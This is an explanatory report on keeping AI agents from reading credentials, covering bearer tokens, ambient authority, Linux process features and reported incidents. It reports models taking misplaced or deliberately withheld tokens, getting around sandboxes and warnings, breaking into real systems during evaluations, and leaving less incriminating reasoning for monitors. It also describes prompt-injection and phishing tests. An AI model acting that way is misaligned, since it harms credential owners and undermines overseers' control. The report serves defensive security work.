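# Keeping AI agents from holding or reading the credentials that grant their own authority

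## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold a credential?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run code and call tools. Companies use agents to write software, query databases, answer email and manage cloud servers, and much of that work touches systems that turn away anonymous requests. To get in, a request has to carry a credential: a secret, such as an API key, token, password or private key, that a system accepts as proof of permission. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.)

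To hold a credential, or have custody of it, is to be able to read or copy it. An agent can do a lot of authenticated work without custody, because a separate process can keep the key and add it to requests the agent writes. The agent then gets its replies without ever seeing the key. The distinction between holding and using a credential matters because many credentials work equally well for anyone who has a copy, and because agents read a lot of text written by strangers.

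### One request, from instruction to service

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test and then open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) on the code-hosting service GitHub. The instruction goes to the harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. The harness combines the instruction with earlier messages and a description of the available tools, and sends all this text, called the context, to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this request already needs a credential, the customer's API key for the provider.

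The model responds in text, which may include a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite". The model doesn't open files or network connections itself. The harness reads the tool call and runs the command in the sandbox, the restricted environment (a process, container or virtual machine) where the agent's code runs. It then adds the command's output to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops making tool calls. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* also describes the session, an append-only log of everything that happened. So a secret in any command's output enters both the model's context and a lasting record, unless the harness strips it first.

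Most of the job, including reading source files, changing a line and running the tests, happens inside the sandbox and needs no credential for any outside service. Downloading a private software package may need one, and pushing the new branch to GitHub and opening the pull request both do. Whenever a credential is needed, some process has to put a secret into a request, and the competing designs differ mainly in which process does this.

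GitHub then checks whose request this is (authentication) and whether that party may do what the request asks (authorization). The web's error codes distinguish the two. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, assign code 401 to a token that has expired or is otherwise invalid, and code 403 to a valid token whose scope, meaning its permissions, does not cover the request. The official label for 401 is "Unauthorized", even though the code signals a failure of authentication. Custody of a token affects authentication, while the token's permissions limit the damage if someone misuses it. Narrowing those permissions, for example from deleting fifty repositories to reading one, does not make the token harder to copy.

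### Bearer tokens, OAuth and MCP

Under the internet standard for bearer tokens (Jones and Hardt), anyone who possesses a token can use it in any way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The service receives a string of characters, checks that it is genuine and current, and serves the request. Nothing in the request ties the string to the program or machine that first received it, so a copy taken from last week's log and sent from another continent works just as well until the token expires or its issuer revokes it.

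The standard requires encryption in transit and warns against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers tend to log. Those precautions keep eavesdroppers out, but they don't stop an agent from reading the token, because its code runs at the sending end of the connection, where the token is in plain text. Short lifetimes help somewhat. The standard's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for obtaining new access tokens, so a thief who copies both can keep access for more than an hour.

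Many bearer tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without receiving the user's password. The user approves the access at an authorization server, which issues the program a token with a stated scope and lifetime. The program then presents that token to the service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and tools. A developer exposes a resource, such as a database or a calendar, through an MCP server, and any AI application that supports the protocol can connect to it as a client.

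The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of its access rules, combines the two standards. For servers that clients reach over the web, it prescribes OAuth, with a bearer token in every request, and requires each server to reject tokens that were not meant for it. A token stolen from one server's traffic therefore won't work at another server, but the thief can still use it at the first. For servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text with the client directly, the document tells implementers to take credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth, which is how many secrets reach agents.

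### Four degrees of access

To say that an agent "has" a key blurs differences that decide how safe the key is. Four degrees of access cover the arrangements in use:

1. *In context*: the secret is part of the text that the model reads.
2. *Readable*: the secret is not in the context, but code that the model can run is able to read it.
3. *Usable*: another process applies the secret to the agent's requests, and nothing that the agent runs can read it.
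4. *Out of reach*: the agent can neither read the secret nor cause another process to use it.

A secret enters an agent's context when a user pastes it into a chat or a developer writes it into the agent's standing instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surrounding software may then copy the secret into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Several of these systems are designed to retain data, and deleting the original message does not delete the copies.

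Moving the key out of the prompt and into a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system hands to a program when it starts) stops the automatic copying, but the agent can still read the key. A model that can run commands can print the value, and the harness will then place the output in the context. A script that the agent writes, or a package that it installs, can also read the key and send it elsewhere without passing it through the model, while the conversation shows nothing odd.

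Anthropic had this problem in an early version of its hosted agents. Code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection (text placed in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions) "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". The company then made the credentials unreachable from the sandbox where the code ran.

When an agent can use a secret but not read it, the process that applies the secret runs where the agent's code cannot look. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement in the web version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Inside the sandbox, the version-control program git holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a go-between for network traffic, outside the sandbox. The proxy checks this credential and the content of the request, for instance that a push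 goes only to the agreed branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. The agent can read the limited credential but can only use the real token, so it makes sense to assess its access to each secret separately.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested a boundary of this kind from the inside on 27 September 2026 by running code in the sandbox of a Corvic product. The code called GitHub without an authorization header and got an authenticated reply, and a search of 20 environment variables and 12 well-known file locations found no credential. This was a small functional check by the vendor, with no serious attempt to break through the boundary, but it shows that people can already build and run a system that lets an agent use a credential without holding it.

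According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes secrets available only during a setup phase that installs what the project needs, then removes them before the agent starts work. This works for a key that downloads private packages, as long as no setup script leaves a copy on disk. It doesn't work for the token that opens the pull request, because the agent needs that token at the end.

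An agent can read a credential if any of its tools can, even if a strict setting blocks the others. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox describes a "deny" setting that stops sandboxed shell commands from reading a listed credential file. The agent's built-in tool for reading files runs outside that sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so it may still be able to read the same file.

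### Ambient authority

Agents can often read secrets that nobody decided to give them. The explanation is ambient authority, a term Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use in *Capability Myths Demolished* for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world that has doors but no keys, where each door opens or stays shut depending on who walks up to it. Unix files work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

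When a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal, the operating system runs it under the developer's account, like any other program, so the agent can open every file the developer can. The terminal also passes on the developer's environment variables, where many people keep API keys for their tools. The agent receives those keys even if the developer only asks it to fix a failing test. It can also read any credentials in the files that Anthropic's guide to secure deployment lists as common places to store them, such as a project's `.env` file and the login files for Amazon's cloud, Git and Kubernetes.

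Default settings leave much of this access in place. The Claude Code sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It then restricts where commands can write and which network domains they can reach, but by default commands can still read credential files, and Anthropic ships no built-in list of credentials to block. MCP servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. Codex has stricter defaults on a local machine, with network access off and writes limited to the project folder, but neither limit restricts what the agent can read.

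File permissions do little to keep credentials from an agent, because they only separate one account from another. On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code stores its own API keys and tokens in a file that only the owner's account can open. This is sound protection against other users of the machine, but an unsandboxed command from the agent runs as the owner, so it can open the file too.

The same arrangement can occur on servers as well as on a developer's laptop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common design in which the harness runs in the same container as the files it works on, which puts code execution "right next to your credentials".

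Ambient authority and bearer tokens are worse together than either is alone. A program running under a developer's account can open the developer's files, a permission that made sense for a person at a keyboard. That permission applies only on that machine and ends when the process exits. But if the program reads a bearer token from one of those files, it has a secret that works from anywhere, for anyone who holds it, and can still work after the process exits. Even if the token never leaks, the program can misuse authority that no one selected for the task. This is the root of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone else's ends.

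### The threat model

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the dangers by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker. A user may be malicious or just careless, for instance by running a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that no one asked for; Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Outside attackers can use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

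Prompt injection works because instructions and data both reach the model as text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page or a document. An attacker using indirect injection needs no contact with the agent. A coding agent is open to this kind of attack during ordinary work, such as when it reads a repository's README file.

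The survey by Kim and colleagues classifies threats by what the adversary can access: only outside material, the user's input, or the agent's own model and memory. This is sensible for studying attacks, but it leaves out cases with no attacker, such as a model that takes a key it comes across because the key would help it finish its task. Anthropic's classification by origin suits credentials better, because the owner of a leaked key has the same problem however the leak began.

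When security engineers call an agent "untrusted", they mean that the design doesn't rely on the agent behaving well, whatever might cause it to misbehave. A key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the trouble comes from the user, the model or an attacker. A design that leaves the key inside has to assume the model will behave well, and the available evidence for that is statistical. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. These rates are good for a model but less reassuring for a long-lived key, because one success is enough and an attacker who plants text in public places can keep trying.

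Calling a model untrusted therefore doesn't imply a low opinion of it, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without suspecting either clerk. How strictly to apply the assumption depends partly on cost. In its deployment guide, Anthropic uses the milder comparison with "semi-trusted code" and acknowledges that a developer on a laptop has different requirements from a company that processes many customers' data on shared machines. Anthropic objects to the compromise of giving the agent a token with very narrow permissions, because this relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with a limited token, and such assumptions tend to fail as models improve.

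## Do AI agents take credentials that they can reach?

AI agents sometimes take credentials that they can reach. In some cases a person's prompt told them to, and in others the agent lacked a permission that its task required, found someone's token and used it without being told to. It is harder to establish how often this happens, because most of the published cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which describe individual incidents in detail but mostly give rates for broader kinds of misbehavior. The highest rate so far comes from the simplest situation, in which the user's own message asks for the secret.

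### When the user's prompt asks for them

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee started Claude Code with it. Most of the prompt read like routine task instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

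All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked (the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 99%), not what share of phishing prompts would work. A clumsier prompt might have failed every time. This does little to reduce the risk, since an attacker needs only one good prompt and can test it privately before sending it.

Anthropic's model-level defenses look for actions that don't follow from the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts uploading a key file, a classifier (a model that screens inputs or actions) can detect the mismatch. In the February exercise, there was no mismatch to detect, because the employee's own message asked for the upload. The employee didn't intend to give away cloud keys, but the software had only the typed text to go on.

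Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. That may be generous, since some contractors would have wondered why a setup routine needed to send a key file to a stranger, and the exercise didn't test any contractors. But the comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the key file out of the agent's reach. Afterward, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread that would show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

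### When the request comes from a stranger's text

Models have become much better at ignoring instructions planted in web pages, files and tool results, which are known as indirect prompt injections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these injections in OpenAI's own automated attacks, against 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. Anthropic likewise reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model achieved the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

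As with Claude Opus 4.7, an attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. Gray Swan also tested Astra on 1,810 curated attacks. Based on those tests, OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorized payments, so these figures are not rates for credential theft alone.

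Agents that work unattended on public code give attackers repeated chances to manipulate them. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, lets a project start an agent when someone opens an issue or comments on a pull request. On many public projects, anyone with an account can write such a comment, so a stranger can choose what the agent reads while it may have access to a repository token and a key for the model provider.

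Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and says an outside party disclosed it to the company. A malicious file in the user's workspace folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs, so the upload could not include them. It could have included any key that the user had saved in the workspace folder.

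Successful injections are also hard to count afterwards. Anthropic points out that when malicious instructions in a tool result get an agent to send data out, the log shows only an authorized API call that succeeded. The known cases therefore come from people who went looking for the weakness, and are weak evidence of how often criminals have exploited it.

### When nobody asks

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an incident that occurred while its staff were using the model before release. A user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it, aware that the token belonged to a different user.

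In the other incident, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to ask a Slack bot a question, posting in a public channel from the user's account. Anthropic notes that the model had broad permissions on that computer by design.

Anthropic reports more serious cases in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model shared only with a limited group of users. Earlier versions of this model searched the data of other running programs for credentials. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. They also tried to get around the sandbox and gain extra permissions, occasionally after the harness had warned them not to work around an obstacle.

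OpenAI's models have done much the same. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a remote job that could not read its files in the cloud. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the machine running the job, and restarted the job. The user had asked the model to keep the pipeline running but had not authorized it to find credentials and move them between machines. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked inside a running service's settings, extracted the secret token of the service's bot, and read Slack messages as that service.

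Some of these cases are worse than others. A developer chasing duplicate notifications might well use the bot's token without hesitation, and some users would have agreed to the model using it if asked. The case of the misplaced GitHub token is harder to excuse, because the token's owner had no part in the task. The case of the credentials withheld from Mythos Preview is harder still, because Anthropic had already decided against giving the model access and the model overrode that decision.

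Most of these cases involved an obstacle. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview and found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. A model without Slack or GitHub credentials sometimes searched for them among the resources it could reach. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

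If so, giving an agent a proper way to use the services its task requires should remove some of its reasons to look for credentials. This is an inference from when the attempts happened, and confirming it would require an experiment.

The behavior doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the rules. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations (its internal numerical states) during overeager and deceptive actions. They regularly found activity that they associate with rule violation and security risk, even when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of it. A sterner warning in the prompt may therefore help less than hoped.

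### How often they do it unprompted

Anthropic had an automated monitor check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. It says the monitor found "occasional incidents" in which the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens. Anthropic also collected hundreds of observations of all kinds from staff, but it gives no rate for the incidents.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, only some of which involved credentials. Through monitoring, it also found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). A long task can take hundreds of completions, so the rate per task may be much higher. At 0.01% of completions, an organization whose agents produce a million responses a day could see up to 100 attempts daily. According to Anthropic, the attempts it detected were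 never subtle and often didn't work.

The larger problem is that in many of these completions, nothing blocked the model and no stray token was within reach. A rate across all completions therefore doesn't measure how often a model takes a credential when it is stuck and can reach one, which is what someone deciding where to keep a key would want to know.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer environment on tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. It planted obviously unwanted workarounds in them, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to use these workarounds. But it was more likely than earlier models to use other workarounds that the user hadn't approved, and it did so even when its instructions discouraged them.

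Asking a model outright to steal a key is a poor test, because a model can evidently refuse that request and still take a token partway through an ordinary job. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behavior. The model refused to steal root cryptographic keys, on which the security of other keys depends, when security specialists pressed it to. The check missed the most worrying conduct, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic blames this partly on too little testing of long sessions, where the worst behavior is rare and the automated tester has trouble keeping the scenario convincing.

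### What the harness opens before the model acts

An agent's software can also open secrets without any decision by the model. *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads*, from grith, a company developing a security product for coding agents, reports which files Claude Code and Codex opened during the same small job, adding about 20 lines of input checks to a web service. Claude Code tried to open the environment variables of 752 running processes and succeeded with 256, all belonging to the user's account. These included the browser, Slack, the desktop's credential store, and other sessions of Claude Code and Codex. Codex made no such attempts.

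According to grith, the attempts came from a startup routine in Claude Code that searched every process it could see for the variables set in the user's terminal. The team calls this a reasonable engineering choice and says it saw nothing malicious. It recorded the program opening files, but not what the program then read or did with the contents, so the recording provides no evidence that a secret reached the model or left the machine.

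The test also covered only one task on one computer, with two runs of Claude Code that gave nearly identical counts. The company behind the test has a product to sell. The Claude Code version dates from March 2026, so a current version may behave differently.

Codex still read secrets, despite the zero recorded for it. Before each command it loaded the user's login settings, including any API keys stored there. Both agents also opened a file containing a token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, because the npm program reads that file whenever it starts, though neither agent needed the token for the job. The trace is best read as a measure of how much each agent could reach in a session where neither had any reason to misuse that access.

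### Credentials in the 2026 evaluation incidents

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of these incidents involved credentials, but the conditions were unusual because the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that released models normally have. Taking credentials was a natural part of such a test, and the problem was that these credentials belonged to outsiders.

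Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model extracted application and infrastructure credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

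Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. In another incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application using credentials from a page left open to the internet.

Anthropic first attributed the conduct to the models mistaking real systems for parts of the simulation, but in a later assessment it withdrew its confidence in that explanation. It now attributes the conduct to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 had also tried to use credentials for online payment services to get money for a phone number it needed to register an email address. When researchers reran parts of this incident with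 stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so the ratio does not measure how often models misbehave when tempted. The search missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

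According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and looked online for material that would help them with their tasks. One found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on an improvised message board that other agents could read. The agents used credentials like these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to obtain credentials for its production environment and download four private code repositories.

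A credential that OpenAI had issued on purpose also played a part. Many agents shared one login for an internal store of software packages. They first used it to set up a message board in the store, which didn't require exploiting any flaw. In June, agents in an evaluation exploited a weakness in the store to gain administrator rights from the same login. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July. Narrow permissions had seemed enough for a package store, but they failed in the way that Anthropic's objection to narrow tokens would predict.

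Agents have also found and used credentials during tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise, and found and used credentials to operate the site. These cases show that an agent can find an exposed token without a human thief's involvement, but not that a coding agent would go so far during a routine task.

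### Whether newer models do it less

Newer models have not consistently improved. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 had, although the absolute rates stayed low. It suspected that this was partly because the model was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, a trait that customers otherwise want.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better on most measures. To compare the two models, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn for each, and used a monitor to grade the results. A severity of 3 on its scale means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Other tests placed a barrier in the models' way or planted a tempting target outside the assigned task.

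| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above, in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Sought another way after a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked planted infrastructure outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
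| Flags for credential searching | Fewer | More |

The last row shows the opposite pattern from the others. Astra respected explicit barriers far more often than its predecessor, yet the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials. One possible reason is that no barrier protects a readable token. A model that has learned to stop at an error message may still treat a key in a settings file as something it can use. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, and the flags alone can't confirm it.

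The drop in flags could overstate Astra's improvement. The monitor judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra also showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3, so test awareness expressed in writing doesn't account for the difference.

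Anthropic's models have not improved steadily either. Nearly all the serious incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic credits changes in training for much of the improvement in the final version, but says the tendencies have not disappeared completely. It rated Mythos 5, its next model in that class, slightly behind Mythos Preview in alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends.

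After the evaluation incidents, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These figures cover harmful actions of every kind. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do on a real network. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the card for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty since the incidents.

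Training has therefore made several kinds of overreach rarer in the newest of these models, but none yet reliably leaves credentials alone. Supervision catches some of the remaining overreach. Anthropic says that the automatic reviewer in Claude Code stops roughly 83% of overeager actions. Human review is also imperfect. Users approved about 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code showed them, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up.

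People also tend to give more access to models that behave better. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but said it was probably also the company's greatest alignment risk, because staff gave the model harder work and broader permissions and checked on it less often.

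## By which routes can an agent reach a secret it was not given?

An agent can reach a secret that nobody typed into a prompt or attached to a tool. Operating systems automatically copy some secrets when one program starts another, and they let programs running under the same account inspect each other. Most of these features exist for convenience or debugging, and they predate programs that take instructions from web pages. Nearly all of them can be turned off, but doing so usually breaks something, which helps explain why so many are still on.

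### Environment variables

A developer can set a cloud key once as an environment variable, and every program started afterwards can find it without needing its own settings file. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, a child process gets a copy of its parent's environment when it is created. The variables often come from files that the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) reads when it starts. A key in one of those files therefore reaches every program the developer launches from a terminal, and every program those programs launch.

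*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. Any program started from that shell would have inherited all 12.

Linux also shows each process's environment in a file under `/proc`, a directory of pseudo-files about running processes. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), the file holds the environment as it was when the program started and doesn't reflect later changes. If a service reads its key from an environment variable at start-up and then deletes the variable, the key is still in the file.

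The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides who may read this file with the same check it uses for debuggers. According to *ptrace(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the reader's user and group must match those of the target process, unless the reader has a special tracing privilege, which root (the administrator account) normally has. An agent running under the developer's account meets this condition for nearly every other process the developer is running. This is how Claude Code's start-up routine could open the environments of 256 processes in grith's test.

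To stop the automatic copying, the parent can start each child with only the variables it needs. Fedora's *Tasks Processes*, a guide for programmers, recommends this for all child processes and calls it "absolutely essential" when the new program has a different level of trust. The drawback is that a build may depend on variables for the location of its compiler, the address of a company proxy or the login for a private package registry, and a developer may discover these one failed build at a time. If only one command needs a key, common shells can set the variable for that command alone.

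### What a child process receives

Starting a program on Linux usually takes two steps. The parent first duplicates itself, and the duplicate then replaces its program with a new one. After the first step, the child has a copy of the parent's memory, including any password there. The second step discards that memory, but according to Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*, the new program normally keeps the parent's user account and open files. It also receives whatever environment the caller passes to it. The default is the caller's own environment, according to Linux man-pages' *exec(3p)*, which sets out the common standard for Unix-like systems.

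The new program doesn't receive a key that its parent kept only in memory, but it usually receives one stored in an environment variable. It can also open any file that the account they share can open.

On Linux, a child process gets its own copy of the parent's environment variables, so deleting a key from the parent's environment later doesn't remove it from the child's. The reliable remedy is to revoke the key and issue a new one. Ending every process that received the old key also helps, but not if one has already written it to disk or sent it elsewhere.

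A process refers to an open file or network connection by a number called a file descriptor. When a process starts another program, its descriptors stay open by default, which is how a shell connects one program's output to another's input. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, not at every read. So a child process can read a key file through an inherited descriptor even if its own account doesn't have permission to open that file.

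*PEP 446*, a proposal to change the Python programming language, calls leaked descriptors "a known major security vulnerability" (Stinner, 2013). An untrusted child process might use one to read passwords or take control of its parent. If the child inherits the socket on which a server waits for connections, it can accept new connections and read what clients send. Stinner lists past cases in the Apache web server and in OpenSSH, the standard software for remote logins. An agent's harness may have its session log and its connection to the model provider open when it runs a command, so leaking those descriptors would give the command access to both.

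The usual defense is the close-on-exec flag, which makes the kernel close a descriptor when a new program starts. If a program opens a file and then sets the flag, another thread (a part of the program running concurrently) may start a child process before the flag is set. Since 2007, Linux has been able to set the flag while opening the file, which removes that gap. But Fedora's *File Descriptor Management* points out that programmers must remember the flag for every descriptor, so one library that omits it can leak a file.

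A parent can instead close every descriptor the child doesn't need just before the new program starts. Older code looped over descriptor numbers up to 255 or 1,023, so it missed any higher ones. Looping over the whole range can be slow. Stinner cites a FreeBSD machine with a limit of 655,000 descriptors, where the loop took 300 milliseconds each time.

Python's developers adopted Stinner's proposal in version 3.4, knowing that it would break programs that relied on inheritance. Windows already made file handles non-inheritable by default. Close-on-exec has no effect on a child process that keeps running the parent's program, because it closes files only when a new program starts. Such a child keeps all the open files and a copy of the parent's memory.

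### Reading another process's memory

A program has to have a secret in its memory to use it. Linux lets one program read another's memory because debuggers need to, subject to the same kind of check as reading the environment file. The user and group must match, or the reader must have the tracing privilege. The target must also be "dumpable", a setting that is normally on and allows crash dumps and inspection. Security modules installed on the machine can still refuse the request.

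Criminals have used this route on build servers. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists malware called TeamPCP Cloud Stealer, which read tokens from the memory of the process that runs GitHub Actions jobs. Another program, Mini Shai-Hulud, took short-lived identity tokens from such a process and exchanged them for tokens that could publish npm packages. Short lifetimes do little to stop software that uses a token within seconds of finding it.

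Yama, an optional Linux security module, restricts this kind of access. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Yama*, its purpose is to keep attackers who compromise one application from attaching to the user's browser or SSH session and taking more credentials. It has four settings:

- *Setting 0* leaves the ordinary same-user rule in place.
- *Setting 1*, the default, lets a process attach only to its own descendants. Developers can still start a program under a debugger, but normally need root to attach to one that is already running.
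- *Setting 2* limits tracing to processes with the tracing privilege, so ordinary users lose their debuggers.
- *Setting 3* turns attachment off for everyone, and no one can reverse it while the system is running.

None of these Yama settings protects environment variables. The kernel applies a stricter check to attaching to a process than to reading certain information about it, and Yama restricts only attachment. Reading a process's environment file requires only the weaker check, so an administrator could choose the strictest setting and still leave every key in an environment variable readable by the user's other programs.

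Yama also has a weakness with user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs and privileges. According to the Linux man-pages, the user who creates a namespace has full privileges over the processes in it, including the ability to trace them. Settings 1 and 2 therefore don't protect a program that sandboxes itself in a namespace from the same user's programs outside. If the sandboxed program holds the keys and the agent runs outside as the same user, the sandbox makes the keys easier for the agent to reach.

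A program can protect itself by turning off its own dumpable setting. This stops crash dumps and debugger attachment, as Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026) describes, and it also prevents processes without the tracing privilege from reading the program's environment file. The program ssh-agent, which holds a user's SSH keys, does this. Starting a new program normally turns the setting back on, so a key that a protected program passes to a helper through an environment variable is exposed again. Developers also lose crash dumps and ordinary debugger access when the protected program fails.

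### Crash dumps and swap

When certain errors kill a program, Linux can save an image of its memory, called a core dump, so that developers can diagnose the crash. The image can contain any secrets the program had in memory, and it stays on disk after the program ends. By default, systemd, which manages services on most Linux distributions, stores these images in a system directory and records each crash in the system log.

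Setting the maximum dump size to zero normally prevents this, but it also loses the evidence a dump would provide. Linux man-pages' *core(5)* notes that the kernel doesn't enforce the limit when it sends the dump to another program, as it does on systems that use systemd's handler. That handler applies the limit itself, according to systemd's *COREDUMP.md*, but a replacement might not. The kernel also runs the receiving program outside the crashed program's container, so a program that crashes inside a container can leave a copy of its secrets on the host.

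Secrets can also reach the disk without a crash. When memory runs short, the operating system moves some of the data in it to a disk area called swap. Linux man-pages' *mlock(2)* warns that secrets may remain there long after a program has erased them from memory and exited. A program can lock sensitive memory to keep it out of swap, but suspend mode on laptops and some desktops saves a copy of all memory to disk, including locked memory.

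An agent running under an ordinary account normally can't read the swap area, so secrets there are more likely to be exposed through a stolen disk or a virtual machine snapshot. Disk encryption protects the data while the machine is off, but not from someone with root access while it is running.

### Separate accounts, namespaces and virtual machines

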